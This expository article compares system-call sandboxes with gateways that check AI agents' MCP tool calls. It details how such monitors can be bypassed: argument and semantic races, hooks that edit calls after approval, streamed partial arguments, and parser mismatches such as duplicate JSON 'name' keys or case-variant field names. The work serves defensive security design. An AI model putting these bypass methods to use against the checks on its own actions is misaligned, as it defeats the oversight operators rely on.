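# Are JSON Tool Calls Easier to Intercept and Check Than System Calls?

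## What does a monitor see in a system call, and what does it see in a tool call?

A system call is a program's request to the operating-system kernel, which controls the disk, the network and the other running programs. A program must make a system call to open a file or a network connection. Interposition means placing a checker between a caller and the service it calls, so that the checker can inspect, change or refuse each request. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers and companies built many security tools that interposed on system calls to confine untrusted programs. Attackers could bypass many of them, and Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* sorts the reasons into a short list.

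AI agents have brought interposition back at a higher level. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the request to a tool server, the program that carries it out. Many tool calls use the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Some deployments put a gateway between the harness and the tool servers to allow or refuse each call before it runs. The gateway does the same job as the old system-call tools, so it may have the same weaknesses. Whether it does depends largely on what information each kind of monitor (the component that allows or refuses a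 call) has when it decides.

### Why sandbox builders chose system calls

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) addresses the risk created when web browsers passed downloaded documents to helper programs, such as PostScript viewers. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of the interpreter ghostscript let a malicious document start processes and read or write the user's files. The interpreter had more than 60,000 lines of C, too many to prove it free of bugs. Rewriting every helper program was too much work. Changing the kernel was risky because a bug there could expose the whole machine, and a network firewall would have had to parse every file format that passed through it.

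The Janus sandbox rested on the assumption that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted. The monitor could therefore ignore what the program did inside its own memory. Existing programs ran unmodified. Janus allowed a system call only if some part of its policy explicitly permitted it. It controlled file access mainly at the `open` call and always allowed `read` and `write`, because those work only on a descriptor (a small number that stands for an open file) that the program must already have obtained.

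A checker at a higher level of the program would not have worked. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) consider a sandbox that allows the library function `printf` and forbids the system call beneath it. The library shares its memory with the application, so a hostile application can corrupt the library. By contrast, engineers had already designed the boundary between a program and the kernel for isolation.

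### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for such a checker is older than Janus. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized kinds of reference. It has to meet three requirements:

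- It must be tamper-proof, since a monitor that an attacker can alter enforces nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard themselves. Engineers now call this requirement complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

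Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory area, but input and output went through a supervisor program that ran with this check suspended. The system therefore did not always invoke its monitor. Counting the supervisor as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had broken into it several times.

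System-call monitors appear to meet Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor. They run under the kernel's protection, intercept every call, and don't change the rest of the kernel. In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson uses race conditions to bypass three such systems and calls the resemblance misleading. Designers of agent monitors now invoke Anderson's concept too. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorizing tool calls, places a reference monitor in front of execution and requires that nobody can modify the monitor or the path calls take to it.

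### `open("foo")` through Janus

The version of Janus that Garfinkel describes has two parts. A kernel module, `mod_janus`, does the intercepting, and an ordinary program, `janus`, reads the policy file and makes the decisions. When a confined program tries to open a file with the name `foo`, five things happen:

1. The program executes the system call, and control passes into the kernel at its entry point.
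2. A hook at the entry point diverts control to `mod_janus`, because `open` is on the list of sensitive calls.
3. `mod_janus` notifies `janus` and puts the calling program to sleep.
4. `janus` requests the details of the call from `mod_janus`, compares them with the policy and sends back its decision.
5. If the decision is to allow, the kernel carries out the call as usual. If it is to refuse, the kernel aborts the call and the program receives an error.

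The details in step 4 are sparse. On a common 64-bit PC processor, a system call has a number, which identifies the operation, and up to six arguments in registers, which Linux man-pages' *Manual of SYSCALL(2)* lists as `rdi`, `rsi`, `rdx`, `r10`, `r8` and `r9`. A register is too small to hold most file names, so for `open` it holds a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the name `foo` is stored. The kernel receives simple numbers immediately, in the registers, but fetches strings such as file names later, just before it uses them. The monitor therefore has to read the name separately, from memory that the confined program may still be able to change.

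The name in a system call also doesn't determine which file the program will get. The MIT notes give this as the overarching difficulty of the whole approach. To work out which file a name refers to, the monitor needs state held in the kernel. The file `x` depends on the caller's current directory. The path `a/b/c` depends on what `a` and `a/b` are at that moment, since either may be a link to somewhere else. Descriptor 5 could refer to anything, and the monitor would have to check the kernel's table of open files to find out what.

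### The same file through a tool call

Suppose an agent wants to read `foo`. Its harness has already asked the tool server for a list of tools and received, for each one, a name, a description in prose and an input schema, which states what arguments the tool takes and of what type. The model reads this list as part of its input and writes out a choice of tool with arguments. The harness turns that output into a message. On the pattern in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 specification, it looks like this:

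```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "foo" }
  }
}
```

Every MCP message must follow JSON-RPC, a general convention for calling procedures with JSON text, and the `jsonrpc` field gives the version of that convention. The `id` lets the harness match the answer to the request. The `method` field gives the kind of request, and the harness would use a different value to ask for the list of tools. Inside `params`, `name` picks the tool and `arguments` holds the values passed to it. A real request also carries a `_meta` block with the protocol version and the identity and capabilities of the client, which is the part of the harness that communicates over MCP. Over HTTP, headers repeat the method and the tool name.

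The message then reaches the gateway. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one such gateway, ARM, which the harness connects to as if it were the tool server. ARM checks the call against several layers of policy. If every layer passes it, ARM forwards the call to the real tool server, records where the returned data came from, and returns the result to the agent. If any layer rejects it, the tool server never receives the call and the agent gets an error. Janus follows a similar sequence, holding the request while it is inspected and then either releasing it or returning an error.

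The next step has no counterpart in Janus. After the gateway has finished its work, the tool server takes the string `foo` and, if it is an ordinary program reading an ordinary disk, makes its own `open` system call. This call happens in another process, possibly on another machine, and the tool server's current directory determines which `foo` the agent gets.

### How the two requests differ

Unlike a system call, a tool call contains no pointers into the sender's memory. Every value the harness sends is in the text the gateway holds, so if the gateway forwards exactly the text it checked, the agent cannot change those values after the check.

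Tool calls can still refer to state held elsewhere, though. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls returns a handle, which the model later passes back as an ordinary string. The specification's example is a shopping basket with the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`. A gateway can't tell what the handle refers to from the string alone, just as Janus couldn't tell what descriptor 5 referred to from the number. Janus could query the kernel to find out, but MCP has no concept of a handle and therefore no standard way to query a tool server about one. The specification leaves it to the server to check on every call whether the caller may use the handle.

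A conventional program's calls come from code written in advance, while an agent composes its calls as it works. A PostScript viewer, for example, needs roughly the same few files and connections every day. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that the same input can lead an agent to different actions, and that nobody can declare its full set of permissions at deployment when it discovers and picks its tools according to the task. A narrow policy is therefore harder to write for an agent than for the viewer, even if each request is easier to read.

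A kernel has one numbered list of system calls, the same for every program that runs on it, whereas each tool server's developer decides which tools it offers. Under Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools can change over time and differ with the caller's authorization. Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. A rule for `search` therefore has to identify the server, while a rule for `open` applies on every machine with that kernel. Developer-defined tools can also make checking easier for the gateway, because an operator may connect an agent to only three narrow tools, a far smaller interface than Unix has ever offered.

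Steinder and Franke write that system calls have a binary interface with side effects that the POSIX standard specifies, whereas tools have natural-language descriptions, which the model interprets, and undeclared side effects. In their example, an agent reads "clean up old records" and calls `delete_records` with a wildcard. Their description of tools is fair, since an input schema can require `path` to be a string but doesn't specify what the tool will do with it. Optional annotations may describe a tool's behaviour, but clients must distrust them unless they trust the server. However, Steinder and Franke make system calls sound easier to understand than they are. Garfinkel calls the Unix interface tremendously complex, and reports that experienced Unix programmers on his own team overlooked a call that duplicates descriptors. The mistake went unnoticed for several years, even though other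 people read the code.

Despite the missing specification, a gateway has more useful information than a system-call monitor, which sees a connection to a numeric address and then a stream of bytes. Janus did not examine those bytes at all. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls as the harness dispatches them, before any file has changed or any data has left. It reports that the monitor has concrete tool names, arguments, resources and destinations at that point. "Send this message to this person" is a much better unit for a policy than a write to descriptor 7.

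A program enters the kernel through a gate that the hardware enforces, so a check at the gate covers every direct request. Nothing comparable forces an agent's actions through a gateway. Somebody has to set up the deployment so that no other route exists, which means that meeting Anderson's second requirement depends on configuration. *Kairos* (2026) objects to monitors at the dispatch point because they see only the actions an agent declares. It places its own monitor lower, where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead checks the system calls that a tool makes while it runs.

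### Two adversaries and five pitfalls

Janus was designed on the assumption that a malicious document has taken over the viewer and the attacker can run any code he chooses inside the sandbox. That code can make any system call with any arguments. It can also start more processes and threads, and have one of them rewrite memory or rename a directory while the monitor is checking another's request. Threads caused so much trouble that Garfinkel's version of Janus did not support multi-threaded programs.

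A gateway checks calls from an agent that an attacker may be influencing. In the threat model of *Agenra*, the attacker puts instructions into documents, messages or tool results to influence which operations the agent chooses, with what arguments and in what order. The agent may also make mistakes without an attacker, as with the wildcard deletion. Either way, the call is likely to be well formed. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines syntactically valid calls that send data to unauthorized destinations, which a format check cannot catch. The agent has no thread that could alter a message after the harness has sent it, but it can reword a request or try another tool. MCP encourages some of this by advising clients to show tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. An agent with a tool for running code can also write a program that uses threads, which reintroduces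 the hostile process underneath the gateway.

Garfinkel's list came out of several rewrites of Janus. It has five classes of pitfall, and each can serve as a test for a monitor at either level:

1. Replicating the operating system incorrectly: the monitor keeps its own copy of the kernel's state, or its own version of the kernel's logic for reading path names, and the copy stops matching the original.
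2. Overlooking indirect paths: a program reaches a resource by a route that the monitor does not watch, for instance by crashing so that the kernel writes a core-dump file for it.
3. Races: something that the decision relied on changes between the check and the use.
4. Subsetting a complex interface: the monitor forbids some operations, and the remaining ones combine to produce the forbidden effect, as when a program that may not create or rename links renames a directory that contains one.
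5. Side effects of refusals: a program does not expect the refusal and carries on in a dangerous state, like the server programs that asked to give up administrator rights, ignored the error and kept running with them.

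## Which races disappear when the arguments arrive in one message, and which remain?

Races are the pitfall on Garfinkel's list that tool calls seem most likely to avoid, because the gateway already has every argument. Whether this advantage lasts depends on what happens to the message after the check and what its arguments refer to.

### Direct and indirect arguments

Watson uses the term "direct arguments" for the values in registers or on the stack, including pointers. The kernel's entry code copies them once, and the monitor and the kernel both use that copy, so the program can't change them between the check and the use. The data that a pointer leads to, such as a file name, a network address or a list of group memberships, is an indirect argument. The monitor copies this data to check it, and the kernel routine that carries out the call copies it again later. Any thread or process that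 shares the memory can change the data between the two copies.

Garfinkel works through a case in which the Janus policy lets a program read `/tmp/foo` and no other file:

1. Process A calls `open` with a pointer to the string `/tmp/foo`.
2. Janus suspends A, reads the string from A's memory and approves the call.
3. Process B, which shares that memory, overwrites the string with `/etc/shadow`, the file where Unix systems keep password hashes.
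4. The kernel copies the string, which now reads `/etc/shadow`, and gives A a descriptor for that file.

The pointer had the same value throughout. Garfinkel's fix was to copy the string only once. When the Janus kernel module intercepts the call, it copies the string into kernel memory, and both the policy check and the kernel use that copy. The copying took up about a quarter of the module's code, which totaled less than 2,000 lines.

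Developers repeated the mistake after Janus. Dileo (2021), in *Some Musings on Common (eBPF) Linux Tracing Bugs*, describes the same race in monitoring tools that use eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. He recommends that such tools read the arguments after the kernel has made its own copy.

### What Watson's attacks achieved

This is an argument race, which Watson calls syntactic because the attacker changes the literal value. He describes three versions of it:

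- In a race on the check, the attacker changes an argument after the monitor has approved it. Sysjail, a tool that confined processes to one network address, checked the address a process asked for. Watson swapped in another address from a second processor before the kernel read it.
- In a race on the audit, the log ends up with a different argument from the one the kernel used. A prerelease version of sudo, the Unix command for running programs with another user's rights, had a monitor mode that logged each command. Watson made it log the wrong command lines, which hid all the attacker's later activity.
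- In a race on the replacement, the monitor itself rewrites an argument, for instance to redirect a file name into a sandbox directory, and the attacker overwrites the new value before the kernel reads it.

Watson tested three interposition systems: GSWTK, Systrace (on which both Sysjail and sudo's monitor mode ran) and CerbNG. Of the 23 Unix wrappers, or policy modules, that came with GSWTK, 16 had at least one vulnerability. He attacked only some of these and found the other flaws by reading the code. The safe wrappers he describes include one that counts system calls and one that denies all privileged operations. They rely only on the call's number or on the kernel's own record of the process's privileges, and the attacker can't rewrite either.

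On a machine with one processor, the attacker's second process can run only when the kernel pauses. Watson forced a pause by causing part of an argument to be moved from memory to disk. After the kernel began copying the argument, it had to wait several million processor cycles for the disk. During that wait, the second process changed the part that the monitor had already approved. Watson first thought this needed a call with two file names, such as `rename`, but then realised that one string spanning two pages of memory was enough.

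With two processors, the attacker doesn't need a pause. Watson found the right moment by trying different delays and using what the call returned to narrow the range. For replacement races, the attacker could read the memory in a loop until the monitor's new value appeared.

Watson's test machine ran at 3.2 GHz. The window between check and use was often 5,000 to 15,000 cycles (about 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds) in GSWTK. It was over 100,000 cycles (31 microseconds) in Systrace, which passes each decision to a separate process, and over 430,000 cycles (134 microseconds) in sudo's monitor mode. Watson reports a 100% success rate across the packages, and the longer windows were not measurably easier to exploit than the short ones. Making a monitor faster is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who can run code on the same machine.

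### Sending the arguments together

Watson considers a message-passing kernel. The program would send all of a call's arguments in one message, and the monitor would inspect the same values that the kernel then uses. This would eliminate argument races but not semantic races, in which the argument stays the same but the thing it refers to changes.

An ordinary kernel's entry code would need the complete layout of every call's arguments, but that information is scattered across many layers of the kernel. Tool calls don't have this problem, because JSON text marks where each value begins and ends. A tool call is close to the design that Watson recommended to kernel developers.

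All three of his argument races disappear if the gateway forwards and logs the same text that it checked. If it needs to replace a value, it can write a new message in its own memory, where the agent can't change it. The gateway and the server must also read the text the same way, which is a separate problem from timing.

### How the argument race comes back

The benefit holds only if the tool server executes the same bytes that the gateway checked. Ordinary harness features can break this condition.

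Suppose a harness keeps each pending call in a session record. It sends the gateway a copy to check and, after approval, builds the real request by reading the record again. The record then has the same role as the shared memory in Garfinkel's example. A second agent, a later step of the same agent or a bug can change the path in the record after the check and before the harness rereads it. The harness should send the object that the gateway approved rather than rebuild the request from the record.

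Hooks cause a similar problem. A hook is a function that a developer installs in the harness to run before or after each tool call, and it may edit the arguments, such as by expanding a short path, adding a default recipient or removing a password. If the hook runs after the policy check, the server gets unchecked arguments. An attacker doesn't need good timing, because the hook runs in the same place every time. The monitor design in *The Claws in Plain Sight* allows only the object enforced by the monitor to reach the tool, and it repeats the schema check whenever the monitor has removed or transformed a field. A schema check covers the names and types of arguments, so a new recipient of the right type would pass it. Running the full policy check after the last edit is safer.

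When a person has to approve the call, the screen shows another copy of it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* points out that some applications show the user only a tool name or a summary of the action, not the arguments. A user may then approve "send the report to our partner" when the recipient field contains two addresses. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that the system show the user the limits of what they are approving, record the approved version, and enforce that version in every later check.

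Streaming creates a risk of checking too early. A harness can receive the model's output in fragments as the model produces it, including the arguments of a tool call. Suppose a checker has received this much of a call:

```json
{ "path": "/tmp/foo
```

The string may end there, or it may continue as `/tmp/foo/../../etc/shadow`, which leads out of `/tmp` to the password file if `foo` is a directory. The checker can't make a safe decision on the fragment, however carefully it parses it. A gateway between the harness and an MCP server avoids the problem because the harness has to assemble the complete arguments before sending the request. The danger arises when a check runs inside the harness on partial output, or when a harness saves time by starting work on a call before it is complete.

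Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had a flaw of this general kind. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Rashidi (2026) describes the vulnerability in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and calls it a race between the trust decision and the action, though it is also a mistake in the order of steps.

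Little published evidence shows how often argument races occur in tool gateways. Of the 39 papers on execution security in Rashidi's survey, only two fall in its category for races between check and use, and both concern changes in the outside world while the agent is working. The hazards with session records, hooks and streaming follow from how harnesses can work, and no one seems to have measured them.

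### Binding an approval to the whole call

A cryptographic digest can protect an approval from later edits. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a digest of 256 bits, and nobody has a practical way of finding two texts with the same digest. *The Claws in Plain Sight* proposes binding each user confirmation to the SHA-256 digest of the complete call. If *c* is the call that the user approved and *H* is the hash function, the monitor stores *H(c)*. When a call *c′* is about to run, the monitor computes *H(c′)* and forwards the call only if

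*H(c′) = H(c)*.

Changing one character of one argument changes the digest, so the approval no longer applies. This protects against an edited session record and a hook that runs late, provided the monitor computes the second digest after the last step that can change the call.

The same JSON object can have its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and each version has its own digest. The monitor must therefore either hash and forward the exact bytes or first convert every call to one standard form. The digest should also cover the server's identity and the tool's name, or an approval for `search` on one server would be valid for `search` on another. Because the digest protects the text of the call, it helps the user only if the screen showed that text.

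There is little evidence for this design. The paper's test replayed calls against a harmless local stand-in for a tool. In one control, the monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In another, it blocked nine prohibited calls and allowed three authorized ones. The test covered blocking and permitting, but not the digest-bound confirmation.

Zhou and Zhang describe a related system, SUDP, which binds the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. An intermediary holds the credentials for the service, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself. The agent never has the credentials, so it can't send the service a different version of the operation under the same approval.

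A digest does not limit how many times someone can use an approval. If a user approves the purchase of one item and the harness sends the identical request twice, both requests have the right digest. Zhou and Zhang describe a related case in which an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. The system can prevent this by checking the remaining quantity and reserving it in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't both reserve the last item. This race occurs inside the authorization system's records. Watson found bugs of this sort in wrappers too, and sending the arguments in one message does not prevent them.

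### The same message, a different object

A digest also doesn't prevent a semantic race. Garfinkel's example uses symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. The policy allows writing to `/tmp/foo` and `/tmp/bar` but only reading from `/tmp/baz`, and `/tmp/foo` is a link to `/tmp/bar`. Process A requests to open `/tmp/foo` for writing. Janus follows the link, finds that the policy allows both names, and approves the request. Process B then replaces the link with one that points to `/tmp/baz`, and the kernel opens `/tmp/baz` for writing. The string `/tmp/foo` never changed, so its digest would still match. Substituting the resolved name `/tmp/bar` would not have helped either, because process B could have turned that into a link as well.

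The attack works almost unchanged on tool calls. An agent sends a `write_file` call with the path `/tmp/foo`. The gateway checks where the path leads and approves the call, but the link is redirected before the tool server opens the path, so the server opens the wrong file. Another agent, another user of the machine, or a second call that the same agent sent in parallel could play the role of process B.

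Other arguments are references too. A gateway may fetch a URL and find a harmless script, and the tool server may get a different script from the same address a moment later. A record ID can stay the same after the content that someone checked has changed. Zhou and Zhang mention a queued message that is no longer authorized because the contact it was addressed to has changed. The tool's name is also a reference. According to Rashidi, an MCP client may validate a tool's declared behaviour when it discovers the tool and then trust that result on every later call. He traces this problem, and the races in both race studies in his survey, to one design fault, in which the system checks an authorization once and then trusts it indefinitely.

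We can't tell from Watson's figures how serious the remaining races are. He concentrated on argument races because the same attack works on many systems, regardless of the internals of the monitor or the kernel. The two studies in Rashidi's survey give a first indication for agents.

### Windows of seconds

Both studies examine a check that the agent makes itself. The model reads some state, takes time to decide what to do, and acts on what it read, and the state can change in between. This window opens before the gateway receives the call. A second window runs from the gateway's check until the tool server acts on the call. It may be short if software makes the decision, but it lasts minutes or hours if the call has to wait for a person.

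In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these by hand as vulnerable because one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed.

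They tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage vulnerable sequences of calls cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and stopped the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's actual plans.
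- A "tool fuser" joined two risky calls into one operation, so that the model did no reasoning between them.

With all three together, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of calls) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average time between the two calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

The second figure is more convincing. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the fall from 12% to 8% is a change from about eight trajectories to about five, with one model. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference in their evaluation. Nobody attacked the agent, so the study's counts of opportunities for a race, which rely on the researchers' labels, are little evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. Removing the model's thinking time doesn't stop another user from editing the calendar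 in the 0.08 seconds that remain, although Lilienthal and Hong call the fused operation atomic, meaning that nothing can come between its parts.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did trigger races, in agents that operate web browsers. Such an agent looks at a page, chooses an action and then performs it on a page that may have changed. A click at certain screen coordinates is a simple case of a fixed argument with a changeable referent. The paper defines the vulnerability in these terms. Let *s<sub>c</sub>* be the state of the page at the check, *s<sub>u</sub>* its state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. A vulnerability occurs when

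*s<sub>c</sub>* ≠ *s<sub>u</sub>* and Bind(*a*, *s<sub>c</sub>*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s<sub>u</sub>*).

The page may change in other ways without harm, as long as the action still has the same target.

The researchers ran ten open-source agents on five real websites and on nine pages they had built to change on a fixed schedule. In some cases the layout moved, so that a subscription button appeared where the agent was about to click. In others a value changed. For example, an agent told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600 saw a price of $500, but pressed the button after the price had risen to $700. The rest had time limits, such as a one-time password that expired before the agent could submit it.

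Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three resisted every change of layout because they select an element by its identity in the page's structure, not by its position on the screen. If the intended button has gone, such an agent usually gets an error instead of clicking something else. These three agents still failed the remaining nine cases. Identifying the button does not help when the button is the same but the price beside it has changed.

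Jiang and colleagues then added a re-check to one of the agents. While the model is planning, software in the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, a validator checks this record and, if anything has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. None of the 14 races succeeded in ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's prompt had made no measurable difference. The re-check took less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a race window of about 0.13 seconds, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds.

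The pages changed at times chosen to expose the problem, so the failure rates don't show how often races happen in normal browsing. The expired passwords are closer to missed deadlines than to hijacked actions, although all ten agents also failed the cases with changing prices. The re-check had a perfect result because it cancels on any recorded change, and the researchers acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can cause an unnecessary halt.

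These windows are far longer than the ones that Watson exploited:

| Interval between check and use | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GSWTK wrappers | often 1.6–4.7 microseconds | Watson |
| Systrace | over 31 microseconds | Watson |
| sudo's monitor mode | over 134 microseconds | Watson |
| Two dependent tool calls | 1.77 seconds on average | Lilienthal and Hong |
| The same calls with all defences | 0.08 seconds on average | Lilienthal and Hong |
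| Browser agent planning a step | around 10 seconds | Jiang and colleagues |
| Browser agent after a re-check | about 0.13 seconds | Jiang and colleagues |

The average gap between two tool calls is roughly 13,000 times as long as the window in sudo's monitor mode, and even the re-checked browser action leaves a window nearly 1,000 times as long. The attacker's ability to time the change also matters. Watson's attacker ran code on the same machine and could find the right moment by experiment or by watching memory. Jiang and colleagues point out that the owner of a web page can't see when the agent's model will finish planning. A page that makes one change at a random moment in a ten-second step would hit a 0.13-second window about once in 77 attempts, and most of its failures would alert the user. Without the re-check, a change at almost any moment would hit the window, so even a page owner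 with no malicious intent could hit it.

### Holding the object still

Operating systems can prevent a semantic race by not relying on the file's name after the check. Once a program has opened a file, its descriptor stays attached to that file, even if someone renames the file or changes a link. Garfinkel suggested sending all file access through a proxy, a trusted process that opens files safely on the program's behalf, and a later system called Ostia worked this way. A tool server is already such a proxy, because it opens the file, not the agent. It can open the file first, check which file it opened, and then read or write through the same descriptor. A gateway on another machine can check the path but can't do this, so the final check on the file itself belongs in the tool server.

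Where there is no descriptor, the call can name a version that won't change. A branch in a code repository moves with every new commit, so an approval to deploy `main` may cover code the reviewer never saw. An approval to deploy one commit, named by its hash, covers only that commit. Document revision numbers and digests of downloaded files serve the same purpose. For the tools themselves, Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, so a changed definition no longer matches the approved version. However, the signature can't be used to detect new server code behind an unchanged definition.

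Pinning doesn't help when the agent needs the current state, such as a price or an account balance, so the service has to check at the moment of use. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the target object before authorizing the operation, then checks at use that the operation reaches that same object. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser interface that would accept an action with a precondition, such as the identity of the button or a digest of the relevant part of the page, and perform the action only if the precondition still held. The browser would check and act in one step, which would eliminate the remaining 0.13-second gap. Current web browsers have no such interface.

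Tool designers can often build the precondition into the arguments. If a `buy_ticket` tool has a required `max_price` field, the agent can send 600 and the ticket service can refuse the sale if the price is $700, however long the model or the approver took. The gateway can check that the field is there and that its value is within the user's limit without knowing the current price.

The user's approval can go out of date, as well as the object. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of the user's authorization each operation relied on, and checking at execution whether the user has revoked it. If so, this check stops a call that is still queued. Once the request has reached the service, revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel it, and only the service can prevent the effect.

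## Do the gateway and the tool server read the same message?

Even if the gateway forwards exactly the bytes it checked, and their digest matches the one the user approved, the tool server can still execute a different call from the one the gateway checked. The gateway and the server each use their own parser to turn those bytes into a tool name and arguments. A parser mismatch occurs when the two parsers produce different results from the same bytes.

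A system-call monitor and the kernel always read the same call number, but Janus had to reproduce the kernel's logic for reading path names. A gateway has a similar problem with the whole message, because it must predict how another developer's program will read the JSON text. The JSON standard allows programs to interpret the same text differently in several ways.

### One message, two tools

A JSON object is a list of names, each paired with a value. Bray (2017) writes in the internet standard *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259) that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique". In such standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so an object that repeats a name still fits the JSON grammar. Bray writes that software receiving such an object behaves unpredictably. Many parsers keep only the last value, others report an error,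 and some return every pair. A program that gets every pair and stops at the first match will use the first value.

Here is a harmless call, shortened to the relevant fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "name": "get_time",
    "arguments": { "city": "Oslo" }
  }
}
```

Suppose the policy allows only `get_weather`. A gateway that uses the first value approves the call, but a server that uses the last value runs `get_time`. Both parsers comply with the standard. Binding the approval to a digest of the message doesn't prevent this, because both programs receive the same text.

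People who worked on JSON knew about this early on. Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, wrote that in a perfect world the "SHOULD" would become a "MUST", but that this was no longer possible. He suggested that parsers should reject duplicates, and that any parser that accepted them must use the last value. That would have ruled out the disagreement in the example. RFC 8259, published four years later, only describes the different behaviours and warns about them. The Go Blog, which argues that parsers should reject duplicates by default, points out that attackers have already exploited them, and cites CVE-2017-12635, a flaw in the CouchDB database. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability.)

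Bray's standard leaves room for other disagreements as well:

- **Large numbers.** Parsers agree exactly on whole numbers only up to 2<sup>53</sup> − 1, because many of them store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format. A gateway written in Python can read record number 9007199254740993 exactly, while a tool server written in JavaScript would normally round it to 9007199254740992, which may be another customer's record.
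- **Escaped characters.** A sender may write any character in a string as a numeric code. A filter that searches the raw text for a forbidden tool name will miss a name spelled this way, but the server's parser will decode it. The gateway should compare strings only after decoding them.
- **Broken characters.** Some byte sequences do not encode any valid character. According to Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*, the older JSON package of the Go programming language silently replaces invalid bytes with a substitute character, and the newer one reports an error.
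- **Extensions and limits.** A parser may accept text that isn't strictly JSON, for example with comments in it. It may also set its own limits on the size of a message and how deeply its objects are nested.

### The same problem in network monitoring

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) found this weakness in network intrusion detection systems. These systems copied the traffic passing over a network and searched it for signs of an attack. To do so, they had to predict how the destination computer would interpret each packet, but the packets alone did not contain enough information for that.

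The paper describes two ways to exploit a wrong prediction. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination discards. The attacker uses such packets to add characters that break up a suspicious string in the monitor's copy of the traffic. In an evasion attack, the destination accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor misses part of the request. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all were vulnerable to both attacks.

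One of their cases closely resembles the duplicate key problem. The Internet Protocol can split a packet into fragments, which the destination reassembles, and two fragments may contain different data for the same position. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first. Linux and 4.4BSD kept the later data for some kinds of overlap. A monitor without information about the destination's operating system couldn't determine which data the destination had kept.

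The monitor only watched the traffic, so a packet it discarded still reached its destination. Making the monitor more tolerant therefore exposed it to insertion, and making it stricter exposed it to evasion. A gateway sits in the path of the call, so a message it rejects never reaches the tool server. It can therefore be much stricter than the server, though it will then refuse some legitimate calls.

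### Two flaws in the MCP Go kit

MCP has official software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries that read and write protocol messages for developers. In February 2026, *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) reported that the Go SDK accepted misspelled field names, although JSON-RPC defines exact ones. The SDK used Go's standard JSON parser, which ignores case when it matches names, so it accepted `Method` or `METHOD` as `method`. It also treated two Unicode characters, the old long s (ſ) and the kelvin sign, as an ordinary s and k, so `paramſ` counted as `params`. The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected such messages.

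The danger depends on what the proxy in front of the server does with a message it doesn't recognise. If it checks only messages with the exact field names and forwards the rest, a call with altered names passes unchecked. A proxy that refuses unrecognised messages, as Janus did with system calls, would stop that call. Refusing by default isn't enough if the message has both an acceptable `name` and a variant such as `Name`. The proxy may approve the first and ignore the second, while a server whose parser ignores case puts both values into the same field.

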